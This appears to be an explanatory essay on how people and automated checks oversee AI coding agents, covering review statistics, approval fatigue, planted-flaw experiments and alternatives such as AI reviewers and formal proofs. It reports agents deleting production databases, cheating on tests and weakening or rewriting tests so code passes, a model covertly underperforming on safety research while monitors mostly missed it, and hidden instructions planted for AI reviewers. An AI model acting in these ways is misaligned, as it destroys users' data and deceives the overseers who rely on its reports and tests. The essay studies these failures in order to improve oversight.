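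Which incidents become public depends on who wants to talk. Lemkin and Crane were founders with an audience, and both posted about their losses while they were still angry. Companies have reasons to keep quiet. Unnamed employees disclosed the Kiro interruption about two months after it happened. CTech describes a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to cheat in tests, and that OpenAI officials had known for weeks before the episode became public. But the press probably covers a larger share of the AI incidents it hears about than of similar human errors, because a deletion by an AI agent makes a better story than one by an engineer.

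Reports also vary in quality, and corrections are slow to reach them. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. Other reports contain too little evidence to assess. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a Railway customer describes asking the company's built-in agent to look into a connection error and finding that it had deleted the database and set up an empty one. If true, this would cast doubt on Abdelwahab's assurance that the built-in agent holds destructive steps for the user's review. The thread contains no reply from Railway and no log.

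The incidents that approval prevents are the hardest to find. If Crane's agent had asked for approval before deleting the volume and he had refused, he would have had no deletion to post about.

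## Do people catch what agents get wrong?

News reports rarely cover bad changes that were stopped at the approval step, so evidence on whether approval works has to come from studying the people who approve changes. Approvers may never look at the agent's work, or they may look and miss the fault. The difference matters because requiring someone to click an approval button doesn't make them notice a fault. Researchers know a fair amount about how often people look, but much less about what they find when they do.

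### Does anyone read agents' pull requests?

Comments and approvals on open-source pull requests are public on GitHub, so it is fairly easy to measure how often people review them. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared 9,616 pull requests from agents with 5,574 from people in the same fairly popular projects.

Of the agents' pull requests, 71.08% had a recorded review, but AI agents were the only reviewers for 57.63% of those. People took part in the other 42.37%, so about 30% of all the agents' pull requests had any recorded human involvement. The share for people's own pull requests was 31%, which suggests that these projects weren't neglecting agents' work in particular.

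On agents' pull requests, though, 26% of the human comments were commands to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. The remaining comments weren't all careful criticism either, since the researchers counted "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review.

Duma and colleagues caution that someone may read a change and merge it without commenting. They could not detect silent reading, so they counted these changes as unreviewed. The 30% may therefore be too low as a measure of how often people look at changes, but it is probably too high as a measure of careful reading, because even a one-word comment counts as a review.

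Across their full collection of 33,596 pull requests by agents, which includes projects with no human pull requests for comparison, only 15.9% had recorded human involvement. However, a few projects heavily influence this figure. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, used the same collection and found that 22 projects accounted for half of the pull requests, and one project for 8,913.

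The collection also ends in the third quarter of 2025, and review habits have changed since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 projects until February 2026. In mid-2025, these projects merged more than half of agents' pull requests with no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the roughly 14% for people's pull requests. The complaint that nobody reviews agents' code was therefore roughly right about public projects for part of 2025, but it now looks out of date.

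Projects also seem to choose which agent changes to leave unreviewed. In projects that merged some changes without human review, 69% of agents' pull requests for tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the share was between 8% and 14% for every type. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects are sorting agents' changes by apparent risk. If so, skipping review of tests is questionable, because agents sometimes weaken tests to get their code to pass.

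Agents' pull requests also get merged faster than people's. In May 2025 the median time to merge was about 20 minutes for agents and 5 hours for people. By early 2026 it was 2 to 3 hours for agents and about 8 hours for people. Developers may give agents the simpler jobs, and some probably read the code in the agent's own window before they open the pull request, so a quick merge doesn't prove that the review was careless.

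Studies disagree about how much discussion agents' changes get. Agarwal and colleagues found that half of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' changes were merged faster, but four of the five agents it covered drew more comments on average than people did. Both results could be right if many of the agents' changes get no comments and a minority get a lot.

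### Is the person who gave the task an independent reviewer?

Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in each review. These are averages across projects for merged pull requests over the whole period, with every project counting equally:

| People in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
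| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The top row is higher than the 12% for February 2026 because it includes the early months and gives small projects the same weight as large ones.

The share of agents' changes that had an independent human reviewer depends on how the developer who started the agent is counted. It is about 65%, compared with 48% for people's changes, if the agent is considered the author and the developer an independent reviewer. It falls to about 25% if the agent is considered a tool, because the developer is then reviewing their own work. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible.

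Treating the agent as a tool seems closer to the purpose of independent review. The developer who asked for the shop's password-reset page didn't write the code, so they may well spot a clumsy function. But if they forgot to ask that the page show the same message for every email address, they will probably forget to check for it too. GitHub's records can also be misleading, because an agent may work through a person's account. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes this happening at a fintech startup.

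### Reviewers are warier of agents' security changes

Some evidence suggests that people review changes more carefully when more is at stake. Siddiq and colleagues identified 1,293 pull requests in which agents worked on security, for example by repairing a flaw or adding a login check. Maintainers merged 61.5% of those they had decided on, compared with 79.2% of 634 security changes from people in the same projects. The gap was much smaller for changes unrelated to security, at 77.3% for agents and 83.5% for people.

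Agents' security changes also got more attention before they were settled, averaging 2.5 comments compared with 1.0 for agents' other changes. The median time to settle was nearly four hours for security changes and less than seven minutes for the others.

The size of the changes explains much of this caution. Siddiq and colleagues compared agents' changes that had descriptions of similar length. Maintainers merged security changes as readily as others unless the descriptions were long, in which case the merge rate for security changes was about 7 points lower. The researchers didn't adjust for length when they compared agents with people, so part of the gap between 61.5% and 79.2% may also come from agents submitting larger changes.

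Rejection rates don't measure how often maintainers catch mistakes, because maintainers also reject changes when they don't want the feature, have already fixed the problem or are unwilling to read 5,000 lines. Measuring detection would require checking how many rejected changes were faulty and how many merged ones were sound.

Reviewers may also be reacting to who submitted a change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in five projects. People and tools other than the author commented on 89% of the agents' pull requests and 95% of people's, but approved 35% of the agents' and 53% of people's. In a project called crewAI, a deletion of code stalled when it came from a bot's account, while the same deletion was merged under a human author. Being warier of agents' changes may be sensible as a general policy, but in that case the wariness had nothing to do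 with what the code did.

By contrast, *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that agents' pull requests received outside review less often than people's when the contributor came from outside the project and had no permission to change its code directly. The rate was 63.6% for agents and 82.7% for people, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the size of the change and the popularity of the project.

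Maintainers do accept some flawed changes. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports on 675 security changes by agents, which researchers scanned with the static analysis tool Semgrep. In the changes that maintainers accepted from one agent, Devin, Semgrep often flagged new code that could let an attacker reach forbidden files or plant a script in a web page. Some of these warnings may be false alarms, and even the correct ones don't show whether a reviewer missed the flaw or merged the code without reading it.

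### Approving what an agent does

Reviewing a pull request cannot undo a command that has already run, so Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers separately about seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands and opening files that contain secrets. 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

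Among the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some actions without close review. The figure was 67% among the less careful reviewers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The 61% needs some care in reading. It counts anyone who often waves through even one of the seven kinds, and not every request deserves study. A developer who has let the agent look up public documentation forty times has little reason to ponder the forty-first. Other patterns in the survey are harder to excuse:

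- Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of the rest). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents.
- Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, approved six of the seven kinds without close review more often than other developers did.
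- Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to look less closely when an agent did ask, and they showed no sign of using more safeguards to make up for it.

These results don't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless, because heavy users of agents may both hear more stories and approve more requests, in ways that the adjustment missed. But the results weaken the case that warnings and training will fix the problem. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines changed, did approve destructive commands or changes to production settings less often.

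Wu and colleagues describe Anthropic's data from millions of sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, which show what people do rather than what they report. Experienced users switched on automatic approval more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to be moving from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed ("on the loop"). That can be a good tradeoff for slow work that is easy to undo, but it wouldn't have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

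### What developers do instead of reading everything

Surveys and GitHub records leave out most of what happens between giving an agent a task and merging the result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews about this stage with 17 experienced developers. The sample is narrow, since twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before much of the recent progress in agents.

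The developers described four forms of oversight. For the password-reset page, they would look roughly like this:

1. Control in advance. The developer writes standing instructions and lists the files that the agent may never delete.
2. Planning together. The developer and the agent settle how the link will work and divide the job into small pieces.
3. Live monitoring. The developer watches the agent's steps and stops it if it starts changing the payment code.
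4. Review afterwards. The developer reads the changes, runs the page and sends back whatever is wrong.

Much of this oversight happens before the agent writes anything, so it doesn't appear in GitHub's records. The developers put effort into planning because it saved them work during review.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that participants hardly ever monitored agents live, and suspect that small tasks finished too quickly to be worth watching. Most participants never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning, and those who did mainly skimmed it. By contrast, 57% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The later date or the different mix of people might explain the gap, but people may also say they watch when they only glance now and then. A company that relies on a human on the loop should probably check that somebody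 is watching.

Developers talked about review more than any other form of oversight, and how they did it varied a lot. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on the team knowing exactly how its code worked. Others took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a fair account of what it had done, skimming its output for anything odd, or trusting it when they didn't know the subject. One had released a feature in Go, a language the developer hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

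The most consequential shortcut was treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer reasoned that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they would never need to look at the code. The argument has some force, but it depends on people checking the tests. In the projects that Agarwal and colleagues followed, the agents' changes that people most often left unreviewed were changes to tests. If a team relies on passing tests and also leaves them unreviewed, its main evidence that the code works is the part it has checked least.

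Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody has time to follow everything an agent does. That seems fair for prototypes, which is mainly where several of the developers relaxed their standards, but lack of time is a weak reason to skim a change to the shop's login code.

### Why attention fails

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence or their own judgement should make them doubt it. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues that found this bias among programmers, who trusted generated code too much and rated it as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary. The bias is hard to avoid when the reviewer knows less than the agent. One interviewed developer admitted having to trust the model about unfamiliar libraries.

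Repeated requests reduce people's attention further. Research that Wu and colleagues cite shows that people give a warning less attention each time they see it, and that they monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. Suppose one in 500 of an agent's requests is dangerous. A developer who approves every request is right 99.8% of the time and never has to stop working. Careful reading takes effort on all 500 requests and makes a difference on only one. People often call the result approval fatigue, but even a well-rested person would be tempted to approve requests without reading them carefully.

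Agents' code also looks good. When reviewing a colleague's work, a reviewer can take muddled names or a vague description as a hint that the author was confused. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's change can have tidy code, a polished description and its own tests, and still leave the reviewer unsure whether it suits the project. In the survey of 203 developers, 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

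The amount of code also makes review difficult. In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents produce, and 55% found large changes difficult to review. The interviewed developers said that a correction often means starting again, because an agent asked to fix one thing may change several others. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

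The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about people who run industrial plants. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator has to watch a process that nearly always runs well, which people do badly over long stretches, and take over when it fails. This requires more skill than before, but the operator gets less of the practice that builds it because the machine now runs the process.

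Her argument fits code review fairly well. A developer who no longer writes login code has to find the one subtle mistake in an agent's login code. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, yet 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether their skills are fading. Reviewing code also differs from watching dials, because a developer can run the code, ask for an explanation and learn from what they read.

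The share of agents' changes on GitHub that nobody reviewed fell sharply, so the trend there doesn't show a simple decline in oversight either. However, Agarwal and colleagues mention a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Projects might be requiring review more often while each reviewer puts less effort into it.

### Does an AI assistant make people overconfident?

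The standard evidence is an experiment by Perry and colleagues, which Andročec also cites, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to think it secure. The false confidence is the more troubling finding for oversight, because people who believe their code is secure have little reason to check it.

The study is from 2023, though, and is now outdated. It also measured the code that people wrote with help, not their ability to find flaws in an agent's finished change.

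A newer experiment points mildly the other way. In the pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), eight PhD students repaired vulnerable Python code under a 20-minute limit. Their repairs passed 50% of the security tests with help from an AI model and 44% without it. Two of the unaided repairs were fake fixes, and none of the aided ones were. Eight people are far too few for a firm conclusion. But the students also said they trusted the assistant because they understood little about the vulnerabilities, so people can get better results with an assistant even when they trust it without good reason.

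### How many flaws do reviewers find?

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant flaws in code and count how many they notice. The clearest figures predate coding agents. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people, most of them professional developers, review a Java code change containing two vulnerabilities. The change wrote sensitive data to a log, where the wrong people might read it, and scrambled passwords with MD5, a method attackers have long known how to break.

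Everyone was told to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests, which is also how most agents' changes reach a reviewer. One group received no further instructions. The others had to look for security problems, some with a general checklist and some with a short one tailored to the two flaws. These are the numbers who found each flaw:

| Instructions | Sensitive data in the log | MD5 for passwords |
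|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with a general checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

In an ordinary review, 3% of reviewers found one flaw and 21% found the other. Asking reviewers to look for security problems raised these rates to 46% and 61%, and adding a checklist made no further significant difference. Counting both flaws together, ordinary reviewers found 12% of the flaws they could have found, and those asked to look for security problems found 54%, about four and a half times as much. The eightfold improvement that Braz and colleagues describe is a ratio of odds.

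This is evidence that review fails even when people don't skip it, because these reviewers had the code in front of them and nothing else to do. Some who missed the flaws said they had been thinking about the structure of the code, and one assumed somebody else would do a separate security check. The only ordinary reviewer to notice the logged data worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake.

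A team could easily add the instruction to look for security problems to every important review, but it might not keep working as well. The participants read it once, at the start of an unusual task, while a line on every pull request would soon become another repeated prompt. Even the people who were looking for flaws missed nearly half of them.

The experiment also tested only two flaws in one human-written change, and only 150 of the 522 people who opened the study gave usable answers. Its results shouldn't be read as the detection rate for reviewers in general.

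There is much less evidence about AI-written code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant. Only two people caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One saw at once that the AI's code for editing a profile accepted whatever identity the user claimed, so anyone could have edited anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether it had further concerns, and it raised one. The remaining 12 include both people who didn't check for security and people who checked but were satisfied with vulnerable code.

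In an experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed code with no help, starting from a review by ChatGPT, or starting from a made-up review that correctly listed every important problem. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports what appears to be the same experiment. The AI's reviews drew developers' attention to particular places and led them to find more minor problems, but developers didn't find more of the serious ones, save time or feel more confident. AI reviewers have improved a great deal since 2024, but a better one would still influence where the person looks, which is a disadvantage if the serious flaw is somewhere else.

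AI has been far more helpful to penetration testers, who attack running software to find its weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), testers who could use an AI model produced 173% more findings that experts accepted as genuine than testers who worked alone. They also submitted more possible findings for the experts to check (411 compared with 139), and some reports attributed a real flaw to the wrong system. But penetration testers set out to find vulnerabilities and can try an attack to see whether it works, while most code reviewers are only deciding whether a change looks ready to merge.

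Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which professional reviewers with a normal workload review a current agent's pull requests containing planted vulnerabilities, with and without AI help. Counting how many they find in each case would settle the matter. Until someone does this, a company could test its own merge approval by planting a few harmless flaws and checking how many of them its reviewers catch.

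## Can tests, analysis tools and other AI systems replace the human reviewer?

A substitute for human code review doesn't have to be very good to be an improvement. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, people doing an ordinary review found only 12% of the planted flaws. If automated checks can find more at lower cost, requiring a person to read every change may protect users less than better checks would.

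### The case for full automation

The most obvious argument for replacing human reviewers is the volume of code. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, cite a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents. At 300 lines an hour, a fairly brisk pace for careful reading, 15,000 lines would take 50 hours, so one developer using agents can produce more code than one full-time reviewer can read. In *Is Code Review Dead?*, Finster argues for engineering a replacement for reading the code, and the only alternative he sees is to stop using agents. Latent Space's *How to Kill the Code Review* likewise says, "There is no way we win this fight with manual code reviews."

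In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, makes the fullest argument for replacing human reviewers. Monperrus says that agents can now serve every purpose of code review, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge of the code. A person usually reads only the changed lines. An agent can also read the surrounding files, the tests and the history of every function, then run the code, and its attention doesn't vary with the time or day.

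Monperrus thinks the common compromise, in which agents write code and people approve it, is a dead end. Reviewers approve because the code looks right and the tests pass, so the company gets little assurance and a growing queue of code awaiting review. He also cites research that review takes up 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large companies, and feedback often takes more than a day.

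Waiting for a human reviewer can also be dangerous. If the online shop learns on a Friday evening that its password-reset links are easy to guess, attackers can take over accounts while the repair awaits review. An automated pipeline could test the repair, release it to 1% of customers and reverse it within minutes if logins start to fail.

Monperrus's proposal is milder than his title, since he would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. The reset page might well count as high-risk. His evidence is indirect, because much of it measures how well agents write code rather than review it. He cites studies in which AI reviewers' comments were about as good as those of trained people, but he also argues that people rarely find deep bugs, so matching them is a low standard. Crosley, in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, accepts that agents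 can take over the line-by-line search for defects but thinks somebody or something still has to do a review.

### A team that bans reading the code

StrongDM, a security software company, has gone further than Monperrus proposes. Its AI team's rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. Willison (2026), an independent developer who saw a demonstration, links this approach to the "Dark Factory", a name for software development in which nobody looks at the code.

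*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by the company's technology chief, reports that the team began in July 2025 and soon found that ordinary tests weren't enough, because agents took shortcuts. One was to write code that returned "true", which passes a narrow test without doing the job. Agents could also rewrite a test to match faulty code.

The team therefore wrote scenarios, descriptions of a user doing something from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. An AI model judges the results. The team's main measure, "satisfaction", is the share of observed runs that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built working imitations of services such as Slack and Google Drive. Agents can also use these imitations to test failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

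Keeping the scenarios away from the coding agent is a good defence against agents that tamper with their own tests, but satisfaction is a poor measure of security. A reset page that says "we don't know this address" is more helpful to an honest customer who has mistyped, so the flaw could raise the score. A scenario with an attacker would catch the problem, but somebody has to think of it.

McCarthy gives no figures for defects or security incidents, so outsiders can't compare the method with ordinary review. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) calls it striking that a team building security infrastructure treats human review as an obstacle.

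### Changes that pass the tests but shouldn't be merged

Tests are still the best protection against breaking something that used to work. They are easy to repeat, and a good one fails for the same reason every time. But they cover only what somebody specified, so a change can pass them all and still be one that the maintainers would reject.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' test-passing changes, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback as a human developer would. The result still weakens Monperrus's case, since he relies heavily on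 SWE-bench scores.

Newer models do better, but the gap remains. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, grades changes by whether a maintainer would accept them. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. A solution scores zero if it fails any of the developers' blocking criteria. Otherwise, it gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

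The tasks leave some requirements unstated by design. For example, the request may describe a bug in one part of the program when a similar part has the same bug. At the shop, an agent might correct the message on the reset page but leave the same leak on the sign-up page, and every test written for the reset page would still pass.

At the launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Kimi K3 17.7%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in Anthropic's comparison. Blocked solutions score zero and the rest can score up to 100%, so this figure doesn't show what share of the model's changes maintainers would merge. A little over half of the attempts may have passed the blocking criteria, or many more may have passed but lost marks on other criteria.

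The benchmark has no human score for comparison either. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks found cases that the original changes had missed. The changes people merged might therefore also score well below the maximum. During one of these checks, an agent found a vulnerability in code that a project had already accepted, which is a small point in favour of AI review.

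Tests are also weak evidence that a security repair works. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complicated vulnerabilities. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known attack and changed nothing else by mistake. Both models had a low success rate. They often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added fragile checks that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Six difficult cases can't give a general failure rate, but they show how a pipeline could mark a vulnerability as fixed when it isn't.

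### What static analysis adds

Static analysis tools work best on mistakes with a recognisable form, such as inserting a user's text directly into a database query. They can check every change without becoming less thorough over time.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* tested whether a model could repair the flaws that analysis tools find. Four Claude models wrote programs for 26 requests that tend to produce security flaws, a separate AI reviewer commented on each program, and the original model repaired it. Repairs based on the reviewer's comments alone reduced the tools' warnings by 9% to 54%, depending on the model. When the model also received the tools' warnings, repairs reduced them by 29% to 69%, and the average fell from about 1.3 warnings per program to 0.6.

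Between 15% and 22% of repairs introduced at least one new type of warning, so a pipeline has to check repaired code again. The same tools supplied the warnings and measured the improvement. This is a weakness because Kadam found that fewer warnings often don't mean more secure code.

The tools also miss a lot. In the test of Copilot's code that Santos de Moura and colleagues describe, a tool found the expected weakness in far fewer samples than people did. A tool would probably also miss the reset page's revealing message. Both versions of the message are ordinary code, and one is wrong only because it goes against the shop's intentions.

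False alarms are the other familiar problem, and AI can help reduce them. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites a system by Agrawal and Ahi in which a model examined each warning in context and removed 91% of the false ones. That would save reviewers a lot of time if the model doesn't also remove many real warnings.

### How much do AI reviewers catch?

An AI reviewer can compare code with its specification, so it may notice the revealing message. AI systems have also become much better at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the share of vulnerabilities found by models on the CyberGym benchmark rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. In CyberGym's main task, however, the model gets a description of a known flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. A reviewer of everyday changes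 has no such description, and most of those changes contain no flaw.

Results on ordinary code review are weaker. *The End of Code Review?* (Vaughan, 2026) describes c-CRAB, a benchmark from the National University of Singapore, on which review agents together handled only about 40% of real review tasks. Those results date from June, so the newest models may do better.

False alarms matter as much as detection, and two figures from Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software suggest very different false-alarm rates. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security company VulnCheck, reports both. By Anthropic's count, 94.2% of its findings were genuine. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports (56%) were not vulnerabilities.

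The two figures may measure different things, since maintainers can agree that a bug exists and still deny that an attacker could use it. The curl figure also comes from only one project. VulnCheck says the scanning service behind the curl reports leaves more of the validation to maintainers. If so, the curl figure is probably the better guide to what an AI reviewer produces when no person filters its reports first.

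The wording of the request also matters. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked Claude Code to review nine short programs and list no more than five vulnerabilities in each. It listed 45, exactly five per program. The programs may well have had that many problems, but the list included "dead code" (code that never runs), which is hardly a vulnerability in itself. An AI reviewer that treats the limit as a target would create work on every change.

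Monperrus concedes that an AI reviewer may silently approve a change when a person would have said they were unsure. He also concedes that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewer in the submitted code, and that nobody has fully solved this problem. He suggests training reviewers to say "I don't know" and using models specialised in security for the final check.

An AI reviewer might also do poor work without admitting it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% when similar tasks were framed as research into making AI more capable. The model didn't disclose this, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The effect was linked to the model's ethical doubts about the research, and a reset page is unlikely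 to raise such doubts. Still, an approval looks the same whether the review was half-hearted or thorough, so a company would have to test its AI reviewer with planted flaws, as it would a person.

### Do different models miss different flaws?

Monperrus's main remedy for missed flaws is to require unanimous approval from several reviewing agents, preferably based on different models. This works less well if the agents miss the same flaws.

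Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, 4% of flaws (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If they miss exactly the same flaws, 20% get past both. In general, if each reviewer misses a share m of flaws and their misses have correlation r, the share that gets past both is m² + r × m(1 − m). With m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, that is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%.

A second reviewer can also raise more false alarms. The table assumes 1,000 changes, of which 100 contain a flaw, and reviewers who each wrongly object to 10% of the sound changes:

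| Reviewers | Flawed changes approved | Sound changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 90 |
| Two, independent | 4 | 171 |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 12 | about 131 |
| Two, identical errors | 20 | 90 |

In the best case, two independent reviewers catch 96 of the 100 flaws, but they also block 171 sound changes. A person or another system then has to decide which objections to ignore.

The available evidence suggests that different models make many of the same mistakes. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, 44% of the tasks were secured by at least one of six models. Based on the models' individual scores, that figure would have been about 76% if their successes had been independent. Kahn and Hastings gave identical requests to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. Of the 17 types of flaw in the resulting programs, nine appeared in all three models' code and only three were unique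 to one model. That study is tiny, and a single AI reviewer found the flaws and merged the lists.

Both results concern flaws that models write, and reviewing is a different task. A model may recognise a mistake it would have made itself, as the models that Blain and Noiseux tested often did. Direct evidence is lacking on whether different AI reviewers miss different flaws. Even Latent Space, which wants to end human code review, says a fresh agent brings "the same blind spots". Until somebody measures how often reviewers miss the same flaws, a company can't reliably estimate the chance that all of its reviewers will miss a flaw by multiplying their miss rates together.

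### Proving that code is correct

A formal proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones a test tries. Somebody first writes the code's specification in mathematical language. A person or an AI system then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step. Unlike every other substitute for review, this method doesn't require trusting the author, because the checker rejects an invalid proof whether its author was careless or malicious.

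Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, provide a precedent. Ferris and Bonilla point out that programmers gradually stopped inspecting compilers' output by hand and came to rely on tests and proofs instead. In 2011, Yang and colleagues ran randomly generated programs through a range of C compilers and found errors in all of them, but none in the parts of the CompCert compiler that its developers had proved correct.

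Formal proof has been too laborious for most software, but AI is reducing the work required. Anthropic says its newest models put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours. Proofs about login code are less deep but involve many more untidy details.

The specification is still a weak point. For the reset page, an agent could prove that every address produces the same message. But the page might take half a second longer when the address belongs to a customer, because it has to send an email, and a stranger could measure the delay to find out who shops there. The proof would still be valid because the specification didn't cover timing. Proof is also hard to extend to a whole shop that depends on browsers, payment companies and other people's libraries. It is probably most useful for small, critical parts, where a person could read a short specification instead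 of a lot of code.

### Gradual release and automatic rollback

Since every check misses something, advocates of automation also try to limit the harm from the faults that get through. The pipeline releases a change to a small share of customers, compares them with everyone else, and restores the previous version if errors rise. This works well for faults that are visible and reversible. If a new password reset page fails for everyone who gets it, releasing it to 1% of customers first spares the other 99%, and the pipeline can restore the old page faster than an engineer who has to be woken up.

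Security flaws often don't show up in these measurements. The revealing message produces no errors, so an automatic system would detect no problem and release the page to all customers. Releasing to a small share of customers also gives less protection against attackers than against accidents. An ordinary customer has one chance in a hundred of getting the faulty version, but if the shop assigns versions at random on each visit, an attacker can keep returning until it appears.

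Rolling back the code can't recall private data once a stranger has copied it, and it wouldn't have restored PocketOS's deleted database. Some changes can't be released gradually, such as deleting a column from a database that all customers share. The case for releasing without approval is therefore strong for a new button colour and weak for a change to how the shop stores addresses, even if both pass the same tests.

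### An operator who didn't read the code

Some people oversee software without reading most of its code. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Quality*, still reviews some code but chooses where to rely on automatic constraints instead. The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's October 2026 case study had less choice. She had no formal training in software and ran a platform that a healthcare practice used for scheduling, payroll and help with notes. Agents wrote the code, and other agents, started separately, reviewed it. The researchers interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

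She kept control mainly by deciding what took effect. She approved or revised the approach before an agent began, tried each change in staging, and decided whether it went into production. She also decided which of the agents' proposed lessons to add to a rulebook that the main agent read at the start of every session. The agents had no access to production data. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question, without showing any model the others' answers.

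She had agents deliberately recreate particular failures to confirm that the tests would catch them. The researchers compared her checks with three published lists of security weaknesses and the US health-privacy rules, and found that they covered 69 of 84 items (82%). That is a good result for somebody without training, though covering an item doesn't prove that the platform is secure.

The worst failures involved things she couldn't see for herself. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so it would have shown 100% if ten out of a hundred checks had failed to run and the rest had passed. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly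 attempted an automatic repair, which disrupted the platform. An automatic rollback that relies on a faulty monitor could cause similar disruption.

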